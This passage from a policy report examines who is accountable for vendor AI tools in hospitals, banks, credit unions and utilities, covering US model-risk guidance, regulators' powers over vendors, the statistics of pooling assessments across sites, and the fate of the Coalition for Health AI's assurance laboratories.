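The contract does not remove accountability either. The patient did not sign it and gave up no rights under it. If the assessor was careless, the hospital may recover some of its losses, but it is still accountable for choosing the tool and having its doctors rely on it. Similarly, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies state in 2023 guidance for banks that using third parties "does not diminish" a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law.

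### An update that nobody announced

Suppose a specialist tests the hospital's summariser in March on 100 records of patients with severe allergies and finds no allergy missing from the summaries. In June the vendor edits the prompt to make summaries shorter, without telling its customers. In July a summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, a doctor prescribes penicillin and the patient nearly dies.

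| Task after the harm | Hired assessor | Regulator with legal powers over the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the tool got worse | Can rerun the March records | Can order a test |
| Obtain the vendor's record of changes | Only if the vendor agrees or has already agreed | Can demand it |
| Find other hospitals with the same fault | Can ask, and some may reply | Can require the vendor to report them |
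| Make the vendor restore the old prompt everywhere | Cannot | Can order it |
| Answer for the patient's injury | Only for its own carelessness | Does not take over the hospital's or vendor's duty |

The third row matters most for rare harm. If 5% of patients have a severe drug allergy and the new prompt omits it from one in ten of their summaries, the omission affects one summary in 200. Suppose only one omission in 25 leads to harm that staff trace to the tool, because most of these patients never need the drug or somebody asks them about allergies first. There would then be one such case per 5,000 summaries. A hospital that produces 250 summaries a month would see one about every 20 months and might put it down to bad luck. Together, 200 such hospitals would see about ten a month, but somebody would have to collect their reports to notice.

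The hospital could still have found the fault without legal powers. Rerunning 20 of its allergy records after June would have given it an 88% chance of seeing at least one omission. The vendor is plainly at fault for the hidden change, but people will also ask the hospital why it ran no checks between March and July. The assessor is responsible for whether its March test was competent, but can hardly be held responsible for a version that did not exist then.

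How a court would divide the damages depends on the country and the contract. The vendor may have promised to cover the hospital's losses. Such a promise is worth having, but it only shifts the cost, and it may not do that if the vendor goes bankrupt.

A buyer with enough bargaining power can use a contract to obtain some of the powers a regulator has. A large hospital chain could insist on the right to inspect the vendor's records and require the vendor to obtain similar rights from its own suppliers. A small buyer rarely can, and any rights it did obtain would cover only its own dealings with the vendor. Banking is a useful example of what regulators add, because American bank regulators have written at length about models that banks buy.

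### The 2026 guidance on bank models

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026, together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaces both the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws a handbook on model risk and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

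The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules.

How closely a bank should check a model depends on the model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. Materiality is how much of the business depends on the model's output and what the output is used for. A bank might do little more than list and monitor a complex model that decides which customers receive a newsletter, but it should look much more closely at a simpler model that sets lending limits.

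The agencies call the core of good practice "effective challenge", which means that people with the right expertise and enough independence examine the model critically and have the standing to get it changed. The need for standing is easy to forget. A hospital analyst may correctly show that a sepsis tool does not work and still be unable to get anyone to switch it off.

According to the agencies, a bank validates a model by examining whether its design makes sense, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and continuing to monitor it in use. The bank normally validates a model before first using it. If it needs the model urgently, it may start using it before validation, but it should then tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations and consider restricting its use.

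In a short section on vendor models, the agencies accept that a vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology, but hold that the same principles still apply. A bank should understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, and should keep checking that it is accurate and fit for purpose. The bank's staff or an outside party may validate the model. If outsiders do it, the bank remains responsible, oversees their work and fits it into its own risk management.

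Comparing predictions with outcomes is the check that a secretive vendor can least obstruct. Suppose a bank buys a credit score that predicts an average default risk of 3% for 1,000 loans. The bank expects 30 borrowers to default, but 48 do. If the defaults were independent, chance would seldom produce more than about 41. The bank has found a problem without seeing any code, but it cannot tell from these numbers whether the model is bad or the local economy got worse, since borrowers tend to default together in a recession. To find out, it needs some of the information that the vendor is withholding.

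### Which banks and tools it leaves out

SR 26-2 applies more narrowly than its principles suggest. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also exclude generative and agentic AI from it, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving".

| | Statistical or machine-learning credit score | Chatbot built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with over $30 billion in assets | Within the guidance | Outside it |
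| Smaller bank | Generally outside it, unless the bank has significant exposure to model risk | Outside it |

The OCC's position on small banks is a little confusing. Its bulletin says the guidance applies to all community banks, subject to its limitations, while an OCC (2026) news release says their models are generally excluded. In practice, the limitations mean that a small bank is covered if its models are unusually numerous and complex, or if it does business outside ordinary community banking.

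The agencies have some grounds for excluding generative AI. Their definition of a model centres on quantitative estimates, and a chatbot's answer about card fees is not one. There is also often no later event to compare the answer with, as there is with a loan. But the exclusion means that the agencies give more advice about tools that banks have long known how to validate than about those that are new to everyone. They still expect banks to control the excluded tools, and write in a footnote that a bank's own risk management should determine the right controls for anything the guidance does not cover.

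SR 26-2 is not binding, even for large banks. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for failing to follow it. According to another footnote, however, they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". An examiner could not fault a bank merely for lacking a list of its models, but could act if the bank lent recklessly because nobody had checked its credit model. The examiner's powers to do so come from banking law and existed before the guidance.

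### Guidance for examiners on generative and agentic AI

In April the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. According to unnamed sources cited by The Financial Express, by June regulators were privately questioning banks about their use of AI but were "not yet being prescriptive".

On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) published *Super Intelligence*, a framework that its examiners can use when they look at these systems. The title is misleading to outsiders because the OCC uses the term for what the law has so far called artificial intelligence, including a bank's customer chatbot. The OCC took the term from a recent executive order.

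The framework has 16 components, including a system's purpose, testing, vendors and internal audit. Its most useful idea is to classify risk by what could go wrong and how much the bank has delegated, whatever the technology. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down before deployment what an agent is and is not designed to do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. The OCC also distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from one "on the loop", who watches and can step in.

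The choice between approving each action and supervising the agent as it acts depends partly on staff time. If an agent proposes 200 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to check, approving them all takes nearly seven hours. A bank might let the agent pay small refunds under supervision and require approval above a certain sum. The supervisor needs to be able to stop a payment, which is impossible if the money has left before the screen updates.

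The OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no duties for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank would still be unwise to ignore it, because it indicates what an examiner may ask.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies help supervise about 79% of American banks and that the agencies' umbrella group has published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers. A small bank's examiner may therefore ask about AI even though SR 26-2 does not cover the bank's chatbot.

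### What is left for a small bank

A bank with $2 billion in assets and two analysts might buy a credit score and a chatbot. SR 26-2 probably covers neither. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its earlier guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year. The bank must still obey lending and consumer law and operate safely, and it is responsible for what its vendors do on its behalf. It has the same kind of accountability as a large bank but gets much less advice on how to fulfil its duties.

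It also has less leverage. Many small banks depend on a core provider, a company that runs central systems such as accounts and payments. PYMNTS's *Community Banks' Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* (2026) describes a concentrated market in which these banks have little negotiating power and few realistic alternatives, and may be charged special fees for leaving. A bank with no realistic alternative can make little use of a right to reject an update or end the contract. Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reports that regulators found these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' checks on suppliers.

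In September 2026 the banking agencies proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on third parties. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a looser approach, in which examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its risks. If a young technology company cannot share some information or allow site visits, the bank could decide that other factors make up for this. Banks would remain liable for what vendors do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The proposal would also recognise that banks can work together on vendor risk through a consortium or take account of auditors' results.

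The agencies are taking comments on the proposal until 16 December 2026, Newsroom America reports, and the Federal Reserve has set the same deadline for comments on a separate guide for the community banks it supervises.

The looser approach would spare small banks some pointless paperwork, such as long files on the firm that cleans the offices, but it may also weaken their position with vendors. A bank has more leverage when it can tell a vendor that its regulator requires a document, and vendors read the guidance too, so they would know whether that was true. Firm disclosure rules help weak buyers most, because strong buyers can get the same documents by negotiating.

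Until such rules exist, the bank's two analysts can use the OCC's questions as a free checklist, compare the credit score's predictions with actual defaults, and keep a record of what the vendor refused to provide. That record would help an examiner who has power over the vendor decide what to demand.

### Banks and credit unions compared

Whether an examiner has that power depends on the kind of institution. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets bank regulators examine and regulate technology companies that provide services to banks, according to the Congressional Research Service. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, has no such power over their vendors.

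If a vendor sells the same fraud detector to a bank and a credit union, bank regulators can examine the vendor directly. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) can examine the credit union but not the vendor, and the credit union can hand over only what the vendor chooses to share. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggested that Congress give the NCUA power to examine vendors. The GAO found in 2025 that Congress still had not done so, although credit unions increasingly rely on these vendors for AI. The NCUA once had authority over vendors under a law from the time of the Year 2000 computer problem, and it asked Congress in a paper to restore that authority.

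Kyle Hauptman, the NCUA's chairman, has been more doubtful. In a statement quoted by The Credit Union Connection, he warns that more power over vendors could reduce the quality and quantity of services to credit unions. Banks hold ten times as much in deposits, so vendors already give them more attention. The worry is fair for a small company that serves only credit unions and might find an examination too expensive, but it is much weaker for a vendor that also serves banks, since bank regulators can already examine it.

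Banks seem to think closer supervision of their suppliers would help them. Bloomberg Government's *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers* (2026) describes letters in which banks and financial technology firms asked for more oversight of core providers, calling them a "bottleneck". The letter writers have commercial reasons, since they want it to be easier to switch providers and add other companies' products. Still, industries rarely ask their regulators to do more. The letters also show that legal authority does not guarantee close supervision, because the Act was more than 60 years old when the banks wrote them.

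### Hospitals

American hospitals have no regulator who, like a bank examiner, can visit both the deployer and its vendor. Conteh and colleagues describe several federal bodies and laws that each cover one part of the problem. The last column of the table applies their account to the summariser's June update.

| Body or law | What it covers | Bearing on the June update |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Safety and effectiveness of software that counts as a medical device, mainly before sale | Depends on whether the summariser is a device |
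| Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) | Certification of health software; disclosure about predictive decision support | Depends on whether the tool falls under the disclosure rule |
| Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services | Conditions for hospitals in federal programmes; quality reporting; payment | Mostly concerns the hospital's conduct |
| Health privacy law (HIPAA) | Privacy and security of patient data | Relevant if the update exposed records |
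| Federal Trade Commission | Deceptive or unfair claims and data practices | Relevant if the vendor misled its customers |

None of these bodies follows a tool all the way from design to daily use. Conteh and colleagues identify a break between approval before sale and oversight afterwards, and the June update falls into it. They list four main gaps in American rules: accountability, monitoring after sale, equity and the capacity of hospitals to govern AI. This list is their interpretation of the law and of 22 studies, but the split of powers shown in the table is documented.

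Software is not a medical device just because hospitals use it. The 60-bed hospital should ask the vendor in writing whether the FDA has reviewed the product and, if so, for which use and which functions. A vendor might sell an FDA-authorised tool for reading scans together with a summariser that the agency has not reviewed, and mention the authorisation throughout the brochure.

For devices that learn or change, the FDA has introduced predetermined change control plans, in which the maker sets out in advance what it expects to modify and how it will check the result. If the FDA has reviewed the summariser and the maker has such a plan for it, the hospital can ask whether the plan covered the June change. Otherwise, the hospital depends on its contract for notice of changes.

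Of the federal rules, ONC's disclosure rule, HTI-1, comes closest to addressing the hospital's questions about how a vendor built and tested its tool. Conteh and colleagues describe it as requiring transparency for predictive decision support. The hospital should ask the vendor whether the rule covers its product and, if so, request the required information, but it still needs to test the tool locally.

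Some states go further, including California, which has laws on labelling the origin of data, disclosing algorithms and liability. Conteh and colleagues write that healthcare institutions there should tell patients about an AI diagnostic tool's functions, basis and risks. This duty falls on the deployer, and a vendor's certificate does not fulfil it. Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital that hires an assessor likewise remains the deployer.

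### Utilities and failures that companies share

Like a bank reading SR 26-2, a utility reading any official document about AI in control systems needs to know whether the document is binding or advisory, whether it covers the tool, and whether anybody can enforce it against the vendor. Guidance from a powerful regulator may bind nobody, and a general duty to keep the supply safe may apply to a tool even if no AI document mentions it.

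Company-by-company testing also handles badly the risk that several utilities' models fail together. In SR 26-2, the agencies advise banks to look at the combined risk of several models that rely on the same data or assumptions, and the same reasoning applies across companies. For example, ten neighbouring electricity companies, each with a peak demand of 1,000 megawatts, might buy the same forecasting tool, which then underestimates demand by 5% everywhere on the coldest evening of the year.

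Each company is short by 50 megawatts, which it could normally buy from a neighbour. But the neighbours are short too, and together the companies lack 500 megawatts. Every company may have tested the tool properly and judged a 5% error acceptable because it expected to buy the difference. Somebody has to know which companies use which tool to see the problem, and somebody needs the power to require more reserves or a second forecasting method to prevent it. The companies could agree to these measures themselves, but each would save money by leaving the extra reserves to the others.

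### Whether regulators are up to it

Critics of a larger role for regulators object that many regulators lack the staff and skills to examine AI, and the evidence for this is fairly good. New York City's consumer department found far fewer problems in published bias audits than state auditors did. Independent Banker, a magazine for community banks, quotes a contributor to a government-backed glossary of AI terms as saying that people in bank supervision "are still learning". The Credit Union Connection asks how the NCUA could write better guidance with one board member and a much smaller staff.

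Skill varies considerably between agencies, though. According to CU Times (2025), the OCC has reviewed large banks' AI models over several years and made specific recommendations on bias and complexity, while the GAO found the NCUA's guidance outdated and focused on interest rate models. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use tools they already have. This is plausible for governance, where the questions about an AI agent resemble those about any other delegated task, but less plausible for red-teaming, which few examiners have had reason to learn.

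A regulator with no testers of its own can hire a specialist and order the vendor to cooperate. The regulator chooses the specialist, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories by lot. The hospital could hire the same specialist, but the vendor could still refuse access because the hospital has no authority to compel it.

Power over vendors also lets a small staff cover more banks. Ten experts could examine the few companies that supply most banks, even though they could not properly examine the AI at several thousand banks one by one. The FDIC is considering a variant of this approach, a private standards body that would help certify bank vendors, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026).

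These powers help only if agencies use them. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) announced a final rule, issued jointly with the FDIC, on what counts as an unsafe or unsound practice and when examiners may issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that a bank has to fix something. The rule is meant to focus supervision on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for such criticism, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

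The two sides disagree about how early examiners should be able to intervene. A high threshold for intervention protects banks from criticism over trivial paperwork. But because SR 26-2 is not binding, examiners can act on a badly managed model only through the general rules on legal violations and unsafe practices. If they must wait until the danger is obvious, a bank may already have used a faulty credit model to decide thousands of applications.

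## How far one assessment can serve many organisations

Much of what an assessor learns about a vendor's product is true for every customer. Suppose 100 hospitals buy the same summariser, and each one that can afford a specialist hires one to attack it. The specialists will mostly repeat one another's work, and the other hospitals will learn nothing.

Evidence is reusable if an organisation that did not gather it can sensibly base its own decision on it. NIST (2022), the American standards agency, covers this problem in its guide to assessing security controls. According to The Art of Service's *Reuse of Assessment Evidence*, assessors following the guide judge earlier results by their age, independence and scope, and by whether the system has changed since. For AI tools, a change in the system often matters more than age. The March test of the hospital's summariser lost most of its value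 when the vendor edited the prompt only three months later. A reusable report therefore has to name the version, settings, cases, scoring rules and assessor.

### The common part and the local part

The common part of an assessment would give the same result for every customer, while the result of the local part depends on where the system is used. A hospital can decide which part an item belongs to by asking whether anything it does differently from other customers could change the result.

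| Item | Usually | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's security | Common | The hospital runs the tool on its own servers |
| Documents on training and limits | Common | The vendor trains the model further on the hospital's records |
| Red-teaming of the shared product | Common | The hospital connects its own documents or ordering system |
| Test methods and scoring rules | Common | Local protocols call for different answers |
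| Accuracy on the hospital's own cases | Local | Several sites share patients, laboratory and record system |
| Settings, such as the alert threshold | Local | The vendor fixes them for everyone |
| How staff use the output | Local | Little, even within one hospital group |

A vendor can make more of an assessment apply to all its customers by giving them the same settings, but this may make the tool worse. In San Diego, using a single prompt for every specialty may have caused some of the summariser's omissions. A safer way to share more of the assessment is for customers to agree on test methods, for example by all using the same definition of sepsis.

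Some measures of a tool's performance carry over between sites better than others. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* describes a model whose ability to rank patients by risk, measured by AUROC, varied no more between hospitals than chance would explain. The gap between predicted and actual average risk did vary, though mainly because of one hospital with few patients. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* reports that moving a model from a large hospital to smaller ones in its network changed its ranking of patients only mildly but made its calibration moderately worse. Hospitals can probably share evidence about ranking more safely than evidence about thresholds, but ranking also varies between sites, as it did with Epic's revised sepsis model.

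### What sharing saves

Suppose the common part of an assessment takes 80 hours and the local part takes 20. If 100 hospitals work alone, they spend 100 × (80 + 20) = 10,000 hours. If they share the common part, they spend 80 + 100 × 20 = 2,080 hours, which saves 79%. Ten hospitals sharing the common part would save 72%, so a regional group can get most of the benefit without a national scheme.

The saving shrinks as hospitals' configurations differ. If the hospitals use k different configurations and the common work must be repeated for each, the total is 80k + 2,000 hours. If every hospital has its own settings, and these affect h hours of the common work, those h hours must be repeated at each hospital and the total is (80 − h) + 100 × (20 + h) hours.

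| Situation | Total hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| One configuration | 2,080 | 79% |
| 5 configurations | 2,400 | 76% |
| 20 configurations | 3,600 | 64% |
| 50 configurations | 6,000 | 40% |
| Each hospital repeats 20 of the 80 common hours | 4,060 | 59% |
| Each hospital repeats 40 of the 80 common hours | 6,040 | 40% |

Assessing a few standard configurations adds little work, but each hour of common work that all 100 hospitals have to repeat, instead of it being done once, adds 99 hours to the total.

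Twenty hours is probably too low for the local part of many assessments. If it takes 67 hours, as labelling the summariser's test records would, sharing cuts the total from 14,700 hours to 6,780, a saving of 54%. Each hospital also has to read the shared report and compare it with its own set-up, which would add 500 hours in total if it took each hospital five hours.

### Averages and the hospital that differs

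For rare conditions, hospitals may run short of cases before they run short of staff time. If a tool catches 80% of n cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n).

A hospital with 40 sepsis cases can measure a sepsis tool's sensitivity to within about 12 percentage points. If 25 such hospitals pool their 1,000 cases, the margin falls to about 2.5 points. Bielick and colleagues propose that similar institutions pool cases for conditions so rare that no single hospital could validate a tool. Alternatively, they suggest that hospitals use the tool only for common, well-tested conditions and leave the rare ones to human judgement.

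The pooled average can hide a hospital where the tool fails. If sensitivity is 82% at 24 hospitals and 32% at a 25th, the average is still 80%. The failing hospital would miss about 27 of its 40 cases, which it would notice if it looked at its own results. *TRIAGE* sensibly asks researchers to report results for each site as well as pooled results.

The results in such a list will vary somewhat by chance alone. Even if the tool's true sensitivity were 80% at all 25 hospitals, the lowest measured result would typically be around 68%. A hospital with that result has reason to collect more cases before concluding that the tool works worse there.

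The margin of 2.5 points is also correct only if the tool is equally sensitive at every hospital. If its true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation (τ) of 8 points, the standard error of the average is about 2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 76% to 84%.

A hospital outside the group wants to know how well the tool would work there, and for that it needs a prediction interval, the range in which the true result at a new, similar site would probably fall. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula:

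average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is about 2.07 for 25 hospitals. The prediction interval runs from 63% to 97%. With thousands more hospitals, the confidence interval would shrink to almost nothing, but the prediction interval would still run from about 64% to 96% because the hospitals themselves differ.

Published research can also show a prediction interval much wider than the confidence interval. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. The prediction interval, which estimates the range for a new setting, was 0.660 to 0.983. Someone who saw only the confidence interval would expect a good result almost anywhere. The studies covered many different models, so the range for a single product may be narrower.

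Prediction intervals need results from many sites. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that a 95% interval covers 95% of new settings only on average over many analyses. A single interval may cover fewer, especially if it is based on few studies. According to *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, the new settings must also be "sufficiently similar" to those already studied. Results from four large health systems are therefore a poor guide to a rural hospital with 60 beds.

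### Two studies of variation between sites

Wong and colleagues' study of Epic's revised model shows how little results from a few sites can establish about performance elsewhere. Applying the formula to the study's four AUROCs (0.82 to 0.92), after a standard transformation that keeps the values below 1, gives a prediction interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.98. The tool could therefore be useless or excellent at a fifth health system. The data came from nine hospitals, while Epic counted 731 using the model in August 2025. Because the model was trained locally, the differences in AUROC reflect the configurations as well as the sites.

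Wong and colleagues report that the model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, which was 72% of cases at Emory but 39% at Michigan. If this holds elsewhere, a hospital looking for comparable results should choose sites that resemble it in where sepsis begins as well as in size.

Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, tested 41 models that outline brain tumours on scans at 32 institutions on six continents. They scored how well each model's outline overlapped with an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match. The top-ranked model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions, but the model did worse at some and failed badly on individual patients, even at institutions that had supplied some of its training data.

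The best models scored about the same within each institution, but scores differed much more between institutions. A hospital choosing among the top few would therefore learn more from testing any one of them on its own scans than from their ranking.

### Pooling results without moving records

Hospitals can pool results without moving patient records. Zenk and colleagues sent the models to the institutions, which ran them and returned the scores. Wong and colleagues had each health system analyse its own data and then combined the results. Hospitals can also add up their counts with a cryptographic method that conceals each hospital's count.

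| Method | What leaves the hospital | What others can learn | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the tool to each hospital | Scores | How well the tool works there | Errors in the reference answers |
| Share counts | Cases caught and missed, false alarms | The hospital's caseload and results; in a very small group, perhaps a patient's identity | Whether all the hospitals counted in the same way |
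| Add up concealed counts | Disguised numbers | The total | Which hospital differs |

Sending the tool also gives the hospital a copy, which a vendor may not want. A protected computing environment can keep the model secret from the hospitals and the records secret from the vendor, but both then have to trust the company that runs it. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes an environment run by the company BeeKeeper AI, to which two medical schools supplied records without patients' names.

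In the study by Zenk and colleagues, running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor, but getting the software to work across the institutions took several weeks of emails and video calls. Five institutions never managed to run every model.

The reference answers were also unreliable. When sixteen institutions later let the organisers see their scans, 125 of the 1,201 expert outlines (10.4%) were found to have major errors. Removing these cases hardly changed the results, but nobody outside the institutions would have found the errors if all the scans had stayed private. Hospitals can look for such errors by starting with the cases where a good model's outline differs most from the expert's. In this study, the one-fifth of cases with the worst agreement contained 54% of the errors.

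Hospitals that share only summaries should share counts rather than percentages. Suppose two hospitals each test a tool on 1,000 patients. At one, 9 of 10 alerts are correct, and at the other, 20 of 200. The average of 90% and 10% is 50%, but only 29 of the 210 alerts, or 14%, are correct. Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026), in *FLAM*, simulated four participants with very different data and found that averaging could throw off a common measure of precision by as much as 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the counts first gave the exact answer.

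Concealed addition lets hospitals total their results without revealing their individual counts. Three hospitals each had 40 sepsis cases, of which the tool caught 33, 31 and 13. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. They might send the coordinator 705, −286 and −342. The secret numbers cancel out, so the coordinator learns that the total is 77 out of 120, but not that the tool failed at the third hospital. The third hospital can still compare its own 13 with the group's average of about 26. This method suits hospitals that fear embarrassment, but a group that wants to find and fix failures needs to share each hospital's results, at least with someone its members trust.

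### Objections to sharing

If 100 hospitals rely on one assessor, its mistakes affect all of them. As a small example, Singapore's guide repeated a wrong figure of 10,000 prompts from a guest article. Adding a second assessor reduces this risk and raises the total work only from 2,080 hours to 2,160. If each assessor has a 30% chance of missing a certain fault, and they miss faults independently, the chance that both miss it is 9%. But two assessors with the same methods or data will tend to miss the same things. Lee and colleagues point out that several of their 34 studies reused the same public databases, so the studies did not cover 34 separate groups of patients. The second assessor should therefore write its own test cases, and the hospitals' local tests provide a further check.

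A leak also does more damage when everyone uses the same test, because the vendor can tune its product to the leaked questions. Zenk and colleagues avoided this by keeping the test scans at the institutions. Leaks are harder to prevent when a tool runs on the vendor's servers, because every test question passes through them. The contract can forbid the vendor from training on the questions, and the assessor can replace some of them each year. If the tool scores 95% on the old questions and 85% on new ones of equal difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked.

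Free-riding is a problem because each hospital would prefer the others to pay. In 2024, members of the Coalition for Health AI asked who would pay and how poorer organisations would get access to the findings, according to Fierce Healthcare. A group can give the full report only to hospitals that contribute, and set fees by hospital size. Split equally among 100 hospitals, the 80 hours come to 48 minutes each, so exempting small hospitals from fees would add little to what the others pay. Getting hospitals to supply local results is harder because these take more work. The group could require hospitals to share their own results as a condition of seeing everyone else's.

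Vendors may object that a shared report spreads their secrets among 100 customers, some of which may also buy from competitors. The assessor can keep the details of its attacks confidential and give customers the findings, the version tested, the test method and any unfixed faults. Joint tests can also endanger other customers' data or disrupt their service. In *Guidelines on outsourcing*, a presentation on European banking rules, Rummel (2019) advises planning audits carefully where a supplier serves several clients on the same systems.

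Competition law is a concern when the organisations are rivals. Banks that meet to discuss a fraud detector could end up discussing prices or agreeing to boycott its vendor. They can reduce this risk by sharing only technical findings, letting each bank decide for itself and letting every vendor submit its product on the same terms. Equal terms also help answer the charge that large companies use joint testing to keep newcomers out, which critics made against the Coalition for Health AI. Joint testing can be legitimate. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), which covers financial firms' contracts for important technology services, allows customers of the same supplier to organise audits and tests together where appropriate, according to the text reproduced by Lexaris.

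Each firm remains responsible under the same regulation, as it does under the American guidance. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a European bank using someone else's audit report must satisfy itself that the report is adequate, and must not rely solely on such reports over time. A hospital that adopts the same practice would check that the report covers the version and settings it uses, record why it accepted the findings, and do the local part of the assessment itself.

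An organisation that relies on a shared report may want to claim against the assessor if the report was careless, but it may have no claim if it did not commission the report. The group sharing the assessment can have the assessor accept a duty to each named member, up to a stated limit. An assessor that faces 100 possible claims instead of one will charge more to cover its insurance, which will use up part of what the group saves by sharing.

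## Sector schemes that have been tried

In theory, sharing part of an assessment saves a lot of work. Organisations that have tried it also had to decide who pays, who does the testing and whether a vendor can withhold a bad result. The table sorts the main schemes by their rules on these three points.

| Scheme | Who runs it | Who pays | What is shared | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
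| CHAI's planned laboratories (US health) | A coalition of hospitals and technology companies | The AI developer | Tests on several hospitals' records | Everyone in the plan; in practice, whoever the developer chose |
| Heart laboratory (US health) | American Heart Association and Dandelion Health, a data company | The AI developer | Tests on pooled patient records | The developer; at least one report is public |
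| Assess-AI (US radiology) | American College of Radiology | The sites that take part | Results from tools in daily use | Each site sees its own figures and the national rate |
| Health AI Partnership (US health) | A network led from Duke University | Philanthropic donors | Advice and experience | Members; some guidance is public |
| UK testing programmes | Regulators | Mainly the regulators | Lessons about testing and regulation | Participants in detail, the public in summary |
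| Vendor assessments (US banks) | Industry bodies and data companies | Mostly subscribers | Facts about a vendor's controls | Subscribers |

Readers can judge these schemes by how many products each has tested, who uses the results, and whether it has found a fault that changed anyone's decision. These are better evidence of whether a scheme works than the confident announcements that all of them began with.

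### The Coalition for Health AI's laboratories

In December 2023 the medical journal JAMA published *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, a proposal for laboratories that would test health AI for the whole United States. Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) argued that plenty of guidance on evaluating AI existed but that too little of it was applied to actual models. The nine authors included two federal officials, Troy Tazbaz of the FDA and Micky Tripathi, then the national coordinator for health IT. Another author, Brian Anderson, soon became chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI).

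Shah and colleagues originally suggested starting with a few laboratories that would try different approaches, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance*. They also considered local, commercial and government-run laboratories. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* says that small hospitals would fall behind if every hospital had to build its own laboratory, and that laboratories run by large AI developers would raise ethical problems.

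CHAI's plan was much bigger. In March 2024 Anderson expected about 30 laboratories to open that year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* (2024). He compared them to the independent laboratories that test cars and electrical goods, and promised public report cards for every model tested. In Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024), he said the laboratories should have no "commercial entanglements" with the vendors whose models they validated.

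The coalition had not yet worked out how any of this would operate. In October 2024 about 80 people from its member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. According to Fierce Healthcare, Anderson was meanwhile telling journalists that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

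CHAI certified its first provider, the software company BeeKeeperAI, in May 2025. BeeKeeperAI would run developers' heart failure models on records from two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* gives enough detail to compare this service with the previous year's plan.

| | Plan, March 2024 | First provider, May 2025 |
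|---|---|---|
| Number | About 30 within the year | One |
| Results | Public report cards | The developer decides whether and when to publish |
| Tests on a hospital's own data | Support for these as well as outside tests | None |
| Models | All that CHAI's laboratories test | None in testing and none waiting |

Anderson now calls the laboratories a misstep and says the idea collapsed around the start of 2025. CHAI announced no change until June, and that month he was still telling members that "the assurance labs are not dead". CHAI certified two laboratories in all, according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review.

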